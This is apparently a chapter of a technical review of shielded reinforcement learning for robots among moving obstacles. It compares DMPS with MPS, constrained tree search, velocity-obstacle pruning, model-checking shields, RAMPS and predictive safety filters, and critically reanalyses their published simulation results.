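### Where a plan may end

A plan can avoid every predicted set for three seconds and still end with the robot moving at 15 metres per second, 2 metres from a wall. Koschi and Althoff point out that guaranteeing safety for unlimited time requires each plan to end in a state that is safe forever. In DMPS, the backup policy has to reach such a state.

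A robot can stay safe among static obstacles by standing still, but a moving obstacle can hit a robot that has stopped, and in an open room it can eventually reach any spot. The disc in the earlier example could touch a robot parked 5 metres away after 4.9 seconds. If being safe forever meant that nothing could ever touch the robot, nowhere in that room would be a safe place to park.

Designers therefore often settle for passive safety, which only requires the robot to be at rest if a collision happens. Koschi and Althoff used this standard in a car park test with a pedestrian. This standard isn't sufficient everywhere, because a car stopped on a railway crossing is still in danger. The designer may have to restrict where the robot can stop, for example to places that other vehicles cannot enter.

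Stopping isn't always necessary. A car that follows another at a sufficient distance can stay safe while both keep moving. If the following car has speed v, brakes at b and takes T seconds to react, and the car in front has speed u and brakes at a, then the required distance is

v²/(2b) − u²/(2a) + vT

This version of the formula applies if the car in front can brake at least as hard as the one behind. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with a = 8, b = 6 and T = 1, the distance is 19.7 metres. A plan can end in this state, because the following car can stop in time even if the one in front brakes fully.

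Once the robot has a plan like this, it can follow it to its safe ending even if the next search fails. The old sets contain everything the obstacles could do, including what they have done since. In the car park test, the car followed its old plan and stopped in front of the pedestrian.

### The frozen robot

Large obstacle sets can leave a robot with no verified action except standing still, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an urban intersection, where standing still may be the only action a shield can verify if the designer specifies safety too loosely. She also compares three kinds of guarantee in a drawing of a vehicle and one moving obstacle. With a hard guarantee, the vehicle slows to let the obstacle pass and reaches its goal later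 than with the two weaker guarantees.

Obstacles the robot can't see make the problem worse. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary road users wherever someone could enter the robot's field of view, and assume they might already be moving at the highest permitted speed. According to *Don't double it* (2026), worst-case assumptions about hidden road users can cause deadlocks in dense traffic. They can even be dangerous, because other drivers find the automated car's behaviour hard to predict.

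The problem gets worse as tree search plans further ahead. Suppose four of the discs share a 10 by 10 metre room with a robot that acts every half second and can stop in half a second. To verify its next action under passive safety, the robot needs the sets for one second ahead. These cover at most 15 of the room's 100 square metres, so the robot will often find a safe action. A five-step plan takes 2.5 seconds, so with braking the robot needs the sets for three seconds ahead. These could cover 121 square metres, which is more than the whole room.

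The deeper levels of the tree may therefore contain almost no nodes that pass the test. If so, the tree's exponential growth with the horizon would matter less, because the search would rarely reach those levels. But the robot would also lose the benefit of looking ahead and would depend on its Q-function after the first step or two.

The usual answer is to replan frequently. Half a second later, the robot sees where each obstacle actually is, and the moment that was three seconds away is now only 2.5 seconds away. The predicted set for each disc at that moment shrinks from 30 to 21 square metres, which may open a route that seemed closed. Frequent updates are practical for road traffic, since Koschi and Althoff's program took about 10 milliseconds on average to update its predictions in a test car.

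Past observations also limit where hidden road users can be. If a car has just seen that a stretch of road was empty, a cyclist hidden there now must have entered since. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses this reasoning to let the car drive less cautiously while keeping the guarantee.

Koschi and Althoff say that their earlier work showed set-based prediction doesn't make a car overly cautious. That may be true on roads, where lanes and right of way rule out most of the area, but a crowded square has neither. If people keep walking through the space in front of the robot, even its next action may fail the test every time, and replanning can't help until there is a gap. People would probably step aside for a slow robot, but the sets don't account for this. If they did, they would depend on the robot's actions, so the nodes of the tree could no longer share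 them.

A planner can avoid part of the problem by using the full sets only for the robot's next action and the obstacles' more likely movements for later steps. The safety proof for DMPS requires the full sets only for the next action. With this approach, as with testing only the root, the robot might head for a place that it later finds blocked. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, similarly recommend using probabilistic models for long-term planning and sets for verification.

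### Likely positions

Some probabilistic models predict where an obstacle will probably be by giving a bell-shaped distribution for each future step. Others, including some compared in *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024), draw a circle around the predicted position with the expected error as its radius. Areas based on these predictions can be much smaller than reachable sets, but the obstacle may be outside them. A bell curve has no edge, so any finite area leaves out some probability. Koschi, Pek and colleagues prefer reachable sets for pedestrians because a plan checked against them remains safe even if a pedestrian doesn't do the most likely thing.

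A neural network's estimate of its uncertainty may also be wrong. Conformal prediction instead measures how wrong the network has been in the past. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a tree search that must also handle uncertainty about the robot's own position.

In the worked example, the program keeps the last 30 errors of its one-step predictions and allows a failure probability of δ = 0.05. It ranks the errors from smallest to largest and calculates 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which it rounds up to 30. The 30th error, which is the largest at 0.736 grid cells, becomes the radius of a circle around the next prediction. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 31, the chance that it is the largest, and so exceeds the radius, is 1/31, or 3.2%, which is below the permitted 5%. This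 result does not depend on any assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

The ranks are not equally likely if the crowd's behaviour changes. The adaptive version therefore replaces the fixed 0.05 in the rank calculation with a value λ and updates it after every prediction:

new λ = old λ + α(δ − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and α controls how fast λ changes. A miss lowers λ, which raises the rank and can enlarge the circle. Nineteen correct predictions cancel out one miss, so λ stays bounded only if about one prediction in 20 fails in the long run.

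This correction is very slow with the example's values. Each miss lowers λ by 0.00076, so changing the rank would take about 23 misses in a row. The list of recent errors reacts much faster, because a new largest error immediately becomes the next radius.

In the example, the conformal circle for two steps ahead has a radius of 1.329 cells. The pedestrian's predicted speed is about 0.63 cells per step. If she could walk at up to twice that speed in any direction, her full reachable set would cover about three times the area of the conformal circle after one step and 3.6 times after two. Conformal prediction therefore gives the robot more room here, but the circles still grow with each step.

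Sheng and colleagues use the circles like time-indexed reachable sets. They compute one set of circles for each future step, add a safety distance around each person, and remove branches of the tree that could enter the resulting area at that step. They also work backward from the last predicted step so that the search avoids states from which every action leads into one of these areas.

In the experiments, the obstacle predictions covered only three steps, while the search simulated up to 200. The shield doesn't check anything beyond the third step, and a plan can pass even if it ends in a state where the robot can't stay safe.

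The guarantee is that the probability of keeping the safety distance, averaged over an unlimited run, is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the robot could be too close to someone in 50 of every 1,000 steps on average. Those steps could come one after another, perhaps when the crowd suddenly starts to run. Being too close isn't necessarily a collision, but the guarantee doesn't limit how close the robot gets.

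The past errors must also be relevant to the robot's current situation. Sheng and colleagues used recorded pedestrians, who couldn't react to the simulated robot. Real people might stop to look at it or walk around it, and the program would learn about the resulting errors only after making them.

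## Simulation tests of the tree-search shield

Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with five other methods on 13 simulated tasks. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, trained DMPS agents triggered the shield about a quarter as often as MPS agents and collected more reward. The advantage was large in a few of these tasks and small or absent in the rest. Every robot in these eight tasks had only two controls.

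### Tasks and competing methods

Five of the tasks are static. In two of them, a robot crosses a plane to a goal, with an obstacle either beside the direct route or across it. In another, an underpowered car must climb a hill without falling off the far side. In the other two, a car must drive to a set position, in one dimension or two, without breaking a speed limit.

The eight dynamic tasks combine four layouts with two kinds of robot. In one layout, several obstacles move in small circles between the robot and the goal. In the other three, the goal lies inside one rotating circular wall, two such walls, or two thicker walls that give the robot less time to get through. Each wall has a small opening. One robot, a double integrator, can accelerate in any direction. The other, a differential-drive robot, steers by applying different torques to its left and right wheels.

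Banerjee and colleagues trained every method five times on each task, with different random seeds. Training on a dynamic task lasted 200,000 steps, with at most 500 steps per episode. They tested the agent on ten separate episodes every 10,000 steps, and the results below come from the last test. Each result therefore averages 50 episodes, but from only five trained agents.

MPS is the closest competitor. REVEL combines a neural network with a simpler policy whose safety it can verify. REVEL needs a worst-case model of the environment, which is hard to write for moving obstacles, so Banerjee and colleagues ran it only on the static tasks.

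The remaining three methods have no shield. TD3, which DMPS builds on, received a fixed penalty for each unsafe step. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep the number of violations below a limit, here set to one. None of the three uses a model of the environment to check its actions, so they had less information than DMPS and MPS.

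The published results for the methods with safety proofs list how often the shield intervened but not how often the robot collided. A collision under DMPS or MPS would have pointed to a programming error, because the shield's model matched the simulator exactly.

### Results with moving obstacles

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five trained agents. A shield call is a step at which the shield rejected the learned policy's action.

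| Task | Calls per episode, DMPS | Calls per episode, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Double integrator** | | | | |
| Circling obstacles | 9.3 ± 1.8 | 144.1 ± 26.2 | 13.2 ± 0.0 | −1.3 ± 1.9 |
| One wall | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 11.6 ± 0.0 | 11.6 ± 0.0 |
| Two walls | 4.5 ± 1.2 | 28.3 ± 6.9 | 12.7 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.1 |
| Two thick walls | 24.2 ± 6.4 | 239.8 ± 16.3 | 13.0 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.1 |
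| **Differential drive** | | | | |
| Circling obstacles | 105.2 ± 39.9 | 144.9 ± 39.9 | 7.4 ± 3.7 | 6.3 ± 2.1 |
| One wall | 3.1 ± 1.6 | 7.4 ± 6.9 | 11.5 ± 0.1 | 11.4 ± 0.1 |
| Two walls | 5.5 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 17.6 | 13.1 ± 0.5 | 10.9 ± 1.8 |
| Two thick walls | 18.4 ± 13.0 | 106.2 ± 18.5 | 13.0 ± 0.6 | 8.5 ± 2.3 |
| **Mean of the eight tasks** | 21.3 | 90.4 | 11.9 | 7.3 |

The largest differences are in two of the double-integrator tasks. In the task with two thick walls, the MPS shield rejected at least 48% of the agent's actions, a lower bound based on the maximum episode length of 500 steps. Most of the MPS agents never got past the outer wall, while the DMPS agents reached the goal with about a tenth as many shield calls. Results were similar in the task with circling obstacles. The two tasks together account for 76% of the total gain in return over the eight dynamic tasks.

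With one wall, a planner made almost no difference to the return, because MPS already did well. For the differential-drive robot among circling obstacles, the returns differed by 1.1 points, which is less than the spread between runs of the same method and too small to distinguish from chance with only five runs. DMPS still called its shield 105 times per episode in this task, so its policy had not learned to avoid the danger without help.

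The number of shield calls also depends on how long an episode lasts. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so a robot that gets there in 100 steps can't trigger more than 100 calls, while one stuck at a wall can keep triggering them until the 500-step limit. Some of the reduction therefore comes from shorter episodes. The number of calls per 100 steps would correct for episode length, but the published tables don't include it.

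In the tasks with two walls, DMPS agents needed the shield less and less during training, while in many MPS runs the number of shield calls rose. Banerjee and colleagues explain that these MPS agents explored less over time and headed more directly for the goal, so they kept running into the same obstacle.

The three methods without a shield had negative average returns in all eight dynamic tasks. TD3 averaged 0.65 violations per episode and a return of −3.8. CPO averaged about 4 violations and a return of −9.6, and PPO-Lagrangian about 7 violations and a return of −5.2. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the penalties taught these agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles, and they lost points for every step away from the goal.

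### Results on the static tasks

After training, DMPS and MPS agents almost never triggered the shield on the static tasks. Their returns still differed:

| Task | DMPS | MPS | REVEL | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 32.7 | 8.6 | −41.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Obstacle across the route | 20.2 | −1.8 | 9.3 | 33.0 | 34.1 | −1.2 |
| Hill climb | 81.2 | 85.1 | 11.4 | 9.6 | −21.3 | −30.0 |
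| Road, one dimension | 22.7 | 22.7 | 9.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Road, two dimensions | 24.0 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The task with an obstacle across the route is the most similar of these to the point robot and its box. The MPS agents scored −1.8 without triggering the shield, so they weren't pushing against the obstacle at the end of training. They had probably learned to keep away from it and had never found the way around. A low number of shield calls can therefore mean either that an agent has learned to complete the task safely or that it is too cautious.

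DMPS did better there but was unreliable. Its returns had a standard deviation of 15.2, consistent with three runs returning about 32.6 and two returning about 1.6. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian found better routes but had 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode, respectively.

For the obstacle beside the route, MPS had a mean of 8.6 and a standard deviation of 47.9. Four runs at about 32.6, the level the successful methods reached, and one at about −87 would give these figures. If so, DMPS's apparent 24-point advantage comes from a single failed MPS run.

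In the hill climb, MPS did slightly better than DMPS. Banerjee and colleagues write that both shields consistently outperformed REVEL, but in their results REVEL did better than MPS when the obstacle lay across the route.

### The claimed 76% and 29%

Banerjee and colleagues report that DMPS calls its shield 76% less often than MPS and achieves 29% higher returns. The 76% agrees with their table, in which calls over the dynamic tasks average 21.3 for DMPS and 90.4 for MPS. But the text of the paper gives these means as 24.7 and 124.1, a reduction of 80%. Those numbers don't follow from the table and may be left over from an earlier set of runs.

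The second figure seems to be the wrong way round. Over all 13 tasks, the mean return is 21.3 for DMPS and 15.1 for MPS, so MPS is 29% below DMPS, and DMPS is 41% above MPS. On the dynamic tasks alone, DMPS is 65% higher.

Neither percentage means much, partly because a return has no natural zero. Giving all agents 10 extra points at the start of each episode would not change their behaviour, but it would shrink the 41% to 24%. The average also mixes tasks with different scales, and more than half of the total gain comes from the two static tasks with an obstacle. If the suspected failed run had reached 32.6 like the others, DMPS would be 25% ahead over the 13 tasks. The results for individual tasks are more informative, especially for the two tasks where MPS agents finished with negative returns and DMPS agents scored about 13.

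### What a plan costs

With 100 expansions, ten actions per node and a five-step horizon, each plan took 0.4 seconds on average. The search examined up to 1,000 states, so each state took about 0.4 milliseconds, including simulating the backup policy and evaluating the Q-function.

At 0.4 seconds per call, a trained double-integrator robot would spend about 10 seconds per episode planning how to get through the two thick walls, and the differential-drive robot among circling obstacles would spend 42 seconds. In the simulator this only slows the experiment, because nothing moves while the planner works. Banerjee and colleagues report only the average time, but the designer of a shield for a real machine has to allow for the slowest case.

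The planner is fast enough to use during training. Even if the shield had rejected every action for 200,000 steps, planning would have taken about 22 hours on one processor core. The actual time must have been shorter, since even an untrained agent proposes some safe actions.

Banerjee and colleagues expect that rewriting their Python code in C++ would make it much faster, and that using several cores would divide the time by the number of cores. Their server had 64 processors available, so with perfect parallelisation a plan would take about 6 milliseconds. A tree search is unlikely to achieve this, because it uses the results of earlier rounds to decide which branch to expand next, and cores working at the same time would have to choose branches before those results were in.

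### One, five and nine steps

The experiments on planning depth all used one task, the double integrator with two thick walls. In one experiment, the number of expansions needed to explore ten states at full depth grew roughly exponentially as the depth increased from two to nine steps.

This measure accepts a less thorough search at longer horizons. With ten actions per node, a two-step tree has 100 states at full depth, so ten of them are a tenth of the total. A nine-step tree has a billion, so ten are one in 100 million. The computation required grew exponentially even though the search covered a rapidly shrinking share of the possible plans. Covering a constant share would require far more computation.

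Banerjee and colleagues also trained agents with planners that looked one, five and nine steps ahead. The five-step agent did much better than the one-step agent, with higher returns and fewer shield calls. The nine-step agent learned faster than the five-step agent, but both ended at the same level. Banerjee and colleagues don't say whether the nine-step planner was also limited to 100 expansions. If it was, the extra depth helped even though the tree was extremely sparse.

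Five steps were enough in this task, and the exponential growth in computation with search depth didn't matter once training was complete. The result supports the paper's claim that a short horizon is sufficient, but only for a robot that needs to pass through two openings whose movements it can predict. A robot that had to back out of a long dead end might need a longer horizon.

The comparison doesn't show why the longer horizon helped. A deeper search can find better plans, and training on better plans also gives the agent a better Q-function. Banerjee and colleagues could have separated these effects by training one agent and then testing it with different horizons. They also didn't report results without the Q-function at the end of the plan, or with the planner used only after training. It's therefore unclear how much of the advantage over MPS comes from tree search and how much from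 the agent's learned estimates.

### Two controls and predictable obstacles

The robots in the dynamic tasks have only two controls, far fewer than the six or seven joints of many robot arms. The state is also small. For the double integrator with two walls, it has six numbers: two for position, two for velocity and one for the angle of each wall. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how well DMPS would work in high-dimensional spaces.

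The moving obstacles were also easy to plan around, because the agent could observe their current angles and the planner could calculate their future positions exactly. If the walls had been able to stop or reverse, their reachable sets could have closed off the openings, but none of the 13 tasks included such walls.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a perfect, deterministic model could limit the real-world use of DMPS. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that shields like DMPS also need a representation of the safe states in order to plan. A simulator already stores the position of every wall, but a robot with a camera would have to infer those positions from its images, and the search would treat any wall it missed as open space.

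The agents were also tested in the same layouts they trained in. A Q-function trained for 200,000 steps around the same two walls can give the planner good estimates of what happens beyond the fifth step. In an unfamiliar building, those estimates could be much worse, and the planner might need to look further ahead to compensate.

### Later comparisons and alternatives

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a faster version of DMPS. Other researchers, however, have looked for ways to plan several steps ahead without a tree. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares MPS with two related methods in a simulated hallway with a safe pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drives the robot into the pocket and keeps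 it there, unless the robot has already reached the goal.

The MPS robot retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With a method called gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. Gatekeeper simulates the robot's ordinary controller for up to 10 seconds, followed by the backup policy, and looks for a switching time that keeps the whole run safe. The switching time is the only variable it searches over, so if it tried times a tenth of a second apart, it would have about 100 candidates to simulate, however many controls the robot had.

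The example also shows a weakness that DMPS shares with MPS. Partway to the goal, the robot can be too far from the pocket to get back in time but close enough to the goal to reach it. MPS rejects that state because the backup policy would fail there. DMPS runs the same test on every state in its plan, so with this backup policy a tree search would probably fail to reach the goal too. Gatekeeper can cross the gap because it checks the whole run to the goal before the robot sets off.

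Gatekeeper only decides how long to follow the existing controller. If that controller always drives straight at a box, as the point robot's policy did, the robot will stop in front of the box. DMPS can find a way around because it samples actions the controller wouldn't produce. The review did not include DMPS, so there is no direct comparison of the two.

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with optimisation. Its shield, RAMPS, learns a linear model of the machine's motion and measures the model's largest one-step error on data not used for training. It then solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find a safe sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. The safety limits tighten with each step to allow for accumulated model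 errors. With six controls and a five-step horizon, the program has only 30 unknowns, so it avoids the exponential growth of a tree.

They tested RAMPS on three simulated legged robots and counted safety violations throughout training. One version, which translates the state into learned features before applying the linear model, had these results:

| Robot | RAMPS | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
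| SafeHopper | 172 | 459 |
| SafeCheetah | 26 | 122 |
| SafeAnt | 111 | 1,221 |

These are large reductions on machines more complex than those in the DMPS tests, but RAMPS did not prevent every violation. Its error limit comes from a sample of past data, and the robot may later reach states where the model is less accurate. Ambadkar and colleagues did not compare RAMPS with DMPS.

RAMPS also solves a different problem, because it looks for the safe action closest to the agent's proposal rather than the safe action that would earn the most reward. Every point in its safe region must satisfy all of a set of linear limits. The free space around a box can't be described this way, because a straight line between two free points can pass through the box. With the plain linear version, a robot could brake in time, but the shield wouldn't plan a route around the box.

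## Simulation tests of other look-ahead safety methods

In DMPS, the backup test provides the safety, and the tree search only chooses among the actions that pass. Other planners that look several steps ahead rely for safety on a learned cost estimate, the geometry of moving obstacles, or a computer check of everything that could happen in the next few steps. Their simulation tests show what happens when a safety check is wrong or looks too few steps ahead, and a few measure how much looking ahead helps. The tests did not include DMPS, so they can't show which method is best.

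### Pruning with a learned safety critic

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) defines safety as keeping the expected discounted cost per episode below a limit, where each action can have a cost as well as a reward. This is weaker than a hard guarantee, because individual episodes can exceed the limit as long as the average doesn't.

Their method, Constrained MCTS, relies on a safety critic, a group of neural networks that predict the future cost of an action. The networks learn in advance from a slow, accurate simulator. The planner itself uses a faster and less accurate one. When the search expands a node, it treats each action as follows:

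1. It collects a prediction from every network and computes the average and the spread.
2. If the spread is above a threshold, it ignores the predictions and adds the action to the tree.
3. Otherwise, it discounts the average prediction and adds it to the cost of the path so far. If the total exceeds the limit, it prunes the action.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the path has already accumulated a cost of 0.6. If the critic predicts a further discounted cost of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and the search prunes the branch. If the true further cost is only 0.3, the agent has lost a plan that was within the limit. The opposite error is worse, because if the critic predicts 0.3 and the true figure is 0.5, the search keeps a branch that breaks the limit. In DMPS, by contrast, an inaccurate Q-function can only lead to a poor plan, because DMPS checks safety separately by simulating the backup policy.

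Step 2 is also risky because Constrained MCTS allows an action when its networks disagree, which is most likely in unfamiliar situations. A shield normally rejects any action it can't verify. With a threshold of 0.1, the search ignored most of the predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit. With a threshold of 0.5, the search used less certain predictions too, and the agent stayed within the limit.

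Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that training gradually removes the critic's underestimates. When the planner follows an unsafe path in the accurate simulator, the next version of the critic learns how unsafe that path is. This works only for situations the planner visits during training, and only if the simulator is right. In one test, they trained the critic on a simulator that overstated the accuracy of the robot's sensor. The agent was less safe when the maximum error was 32.5% than when it was 11.7%.

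The main test was Rocksample, in which a rover crosses a grid and collects rocks without knowing which ones are good. It can examine a rock from a distance, but each measurement adds a cost of 1, and the discounted total cost must average no more than 1 per episode. The limit therefore restricts sensor use rather than preventing crashes. The main comparison method, cost-constrained Monte Carlo planning (CC-MCP), adjusts a penalty for costs while it searches.

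| Grid | Rocks | Reward, CC-MCP (1,048,576 iterations) | Reward, Constrained MCTS (1,024 iterations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 7 | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7 | 8 | 9.83 | 11.0 |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 5.26 | 7.14 |

Constrained MCTS earned more reward with about a thousandth of the iterations, and it exceeded the limit less often. The reduction in computing time is probably smaller, because the search also runs the networks at every expansion. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because they had not optimised their program.

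A second test shows an advantage of learning the costs separately. In an 8 × 8 grid, wind pushed the agent down one square with probability 0.3 whenever it was in the top row. The planner's simulator had no wind, while the simulator used to train the critic had wind with probability 0.25. The agent never entered an unsafe square. DMPS uses the same model for planning and for its safety test, so a model without wind would have undermined both.

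### Removing headings that could lead to a collision

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Velocity Obstacles*, Bonanni, Meli and colleagues (2025) prune the tree with geometry instead of a learned critic. Their robot has information on each obstacle's position, size and maximum speed, but not on where it is going. The robot has 60 actions, combining five speeds with 12 headings, and holds each for one second.

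In the tests, the robot had a radius of 0.3 metres. The obstacles had a radius of 0.2 metres and an assumed top speed of 0.2 metres per second. An obstacle's centre can move up to 0.2 metres in a one-second step, so the robot's centre has to stay 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres away from where the obstacle's centre is now. The program draws a circle of this radius around every obstacle within reach and removes all headings that lie between the two tangents from the robot to the circle.

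For example, if an obstacle is 0.9 metres straight ahead, the program removes every heading within 51 degrees of straight ahead. If the headings are evenly spaced, this removes six of the 12, and so 30 of the 60 actions. The program removes a heading at all speeds, although moving slowly in that direction might be safe.

The circles have the same size at every depth of the tree, which keeps the obstacle sets from growing until they fill the room. However, only the next action has any guarantee. After five seconds an obstacle could be a full metre from where it started, so plans deeper in the tree may not be safe.

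Bonanni and colleagues tested the planner in a 10 × 10 metre area with 40 moving obstacles. They ran 50 tests at each of several search budgets, from 10 to 400 simulations per decision. They compared the planner with plain Monte Carlo tree search and with nonlinear model predictive control, which plans by solving an optimisation problem.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Time per decision |
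|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with velocity obstacles | None | About 80% | 0.02 s with 10 simulations |
| Plain tree search | More with fewer simulations | About 20% with few simulations | 0.2 s with 100 simulations |
| Nonlinear model predictive control | More than 80% | Well below 70% | 10 to 15.5 s |

Bonanni and colleagues plot the collision rate of plain tree search but don't give it as a number. No collisions in 50 runs of their own planner would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

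The optimiser's result is weak evidence about optimisation in general. The optimiser planned 70 steps ahead and took at least ten times as long as the one-second step allowed. It also treated a collision as a penalty to weigh against progress towards the goal, so it could choose a plan that led to a collision.

In tests by Bonanni and colleagues, pruning unsafe headings in the search tree alone was enough to prevent collisions, because the robot picks its next action there. When they pruned only in the random playouts below the tree, the robot still collided. Pruning in both the tree and the playouts prevented collisions, but fewer than 70% of the runs reached the goal, and the search could finish fewer than 50 simulations in a second.

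### When no heading is safe

If the robot is inside any obstacle's circle, the program finds no safe heading and the robot stops. Bonanni and colleagues acknowledge that an obstacle can still hit the stopped robot, but they expect this to be rare because people usually keep their distance from one another. They leave obstacles that deliberately cause collisions to future work.

A robot can get into this situation while following the rule. A permitted step keeps it 0.7 metres from where the obstacle's centre was when the step began. During that step, the obstacle may move 0.2 metres closer, which leaves 0.5 metres between the centres, so the two are touching. The robot then stops, and if the obstacle keeps going, it pushes into the robot. The rule checks only that the next second is free of collisions, whereas a recoverability test would check that the robot can stay safe afterwards.

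Stopping may not even be the safest option. If an obstacle is 0.65 metres away and approaching at 0.2 metres per second, it will hit a stationary robot in less than a second. A robot facing away from the obstacle could drive off at 0.3 metres per second and increase the distance to 0.75 metres, but the rule forbids all movement inside the circle.

The guarantee is therefore only a form of passive safety. Even this depends on the robot being slow, because the circles include no stopping distance. This omission hardly matters at 0.3 metres per second, but the robot in the wall example, which needed 4 metres to stop, would require much larger circles.

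The test obstacles also never moved at more than half the top speed that the rule assumed. At every step, the simulator picked each obstacle's speed at random between −0.1 and 0.1 metres per second. Taken literally, this means that the obstacles moved backward as often as forward, so an obstacle would typically end up only about 0.6 metres from its starting point after 100 steps. An obstacle that approached steadily would be a much harder test of the stopping rule.

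Stopping also takes time. If 40 such obstacles were placed at random in the area, a robot at a random free spot would be inside at least one circle about a quarter of the time. This may be why one run in five ended without reaching the goal. In 100 steps the robot could have driven 30 metres, about twice the diagonal of the area.

### Planning without knowing the exact position

Noisy sensors make it harder to prune unsafe actions, because the robot may be in any of several places. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines a shield with a tree search that represents this uncertainty as a collection of guesses about the robot's position. Before the robot starts, a program computes which sets of possible positions are safe. A set is safe if some policy is certain to reach the goal from every position in it without entering an unsafe position. The shield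 blocks any action that could lead out of these safe sets.

Because this computation becomes demanding for large models, Sheng and colleagues also split the model into smaller parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed safe sets for each part. They used the sets either to prune only the first action or to check every action in the simulated paths. Unlike plain tree search, all versions kept the robot safe in their benchmarks, and the search took about as long. Checking every action generally gave higher returns, because simulated paths through unsafe places no longer distorted the value estimates. This supports DMPS's choice to test the whole tree, even though its safety proof only requires testing the root.

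The sampled guesses can miss a danger. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot on a slippery grid moves one square with probability 0.8 and slides two squares with probability 0.2, and an obstacle lies two squares to its east. If ten guesses put the robot two squares west of the obstacle and the program simulates one eastward move for each, there is an 11% chance that none of them slides into the obstacle. With 20 guesses, the chance is 1.2%. The method therefore relies on a sufficiently large number of guesses.

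### Checking every outcome of the next few steps

A model checker is a program that works through every outcome a model allows, so it can't miss a rare event the way a few random samples can. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) use one as a shield while the agent is running. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with maps where a snake can turn only at crossings.

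While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield models every position the two snakes could reach within a set number of steps, with a probability for each choice the opponent might make. For every exit from the next crossing, the model checker then computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision. The shield blocks the exits that are too risky and lets the agent choose among the rest.

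The computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 computations for each horizon:

- Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second.
- At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds.
- At almost 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest took minutes.

Each additional opponent would multiply the number of positions to check. The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield isn't ready. Könighofer and colleagues recommend it for systems with time between decisions, such as factory robots whose tasks take minutes. A robot that chooses a new action every half second would leave almost no time for this computation.

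With this shield looking 15 steps ahead, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games and never lost through a collision. An agent without the shield won 54. Könighofer and colleagues also trained several neural-network agents and let each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it. Two of the agents received a penalty during training for every action the shield blocked. The strict shield blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%, and the permissive one blocked those with a risk above 50%.

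| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained with a shield performed worst when it was removed. The shield had blocked dangerous actions during training, so these agents had fewer chances to learn from collisions. The penalties helped, but the agents that received them still did worse than the agent trained without a shield. With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well.

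DMPS also penalises rejected actions during training. Banerjee and colleagues tested their agents with the shield on, so the few shield calls they measured don't show that the agents would be safe without it.

### Choosing the smallest safe correction

Like RAMPS, the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) uses optimisation to find a safe sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. The sequence must end in a state where the system can stay safe. The system carries out the first action, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. The filter computes its own path to safety, whereas MPS relies on a fixed backup policy. DMPS ruled out veering left without braking in the point robot example. A filter that looks far enough ahead would accept that action if the agent proposed it, because the filter could find the swerve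 that takes the robot past the corner.

But the agent in the example proposes to hold its speed, and the filter would choose the smallest safe correction, which is to slow down from 2 to 1.75 metres per second and keep going straight. One second later the robot is 0.75 metres from the box and has to brake as hard as it can. It stops right in front of the box and stays there if the agent keeps proposing to drive straight ahead. The filter looks several steps ahead, but only to check whether the robot can stay safe, so it does not favour routes that lead to the goal.

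The example also shows a problem that Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments with projection. The closest safe action usually lies at the edge of the safe range, which leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there may be almost none left.

According to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a pendulum and a quadrotor. They learned the model of the machine's motion from data, so the filter could not give a hard guarantee, though it could have with a deterministic model and a known limit on disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles are hard to include in such a filter, and that for fast machines this kind of optimisation often works only with linear models.

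### A shield that relearns the next few steps

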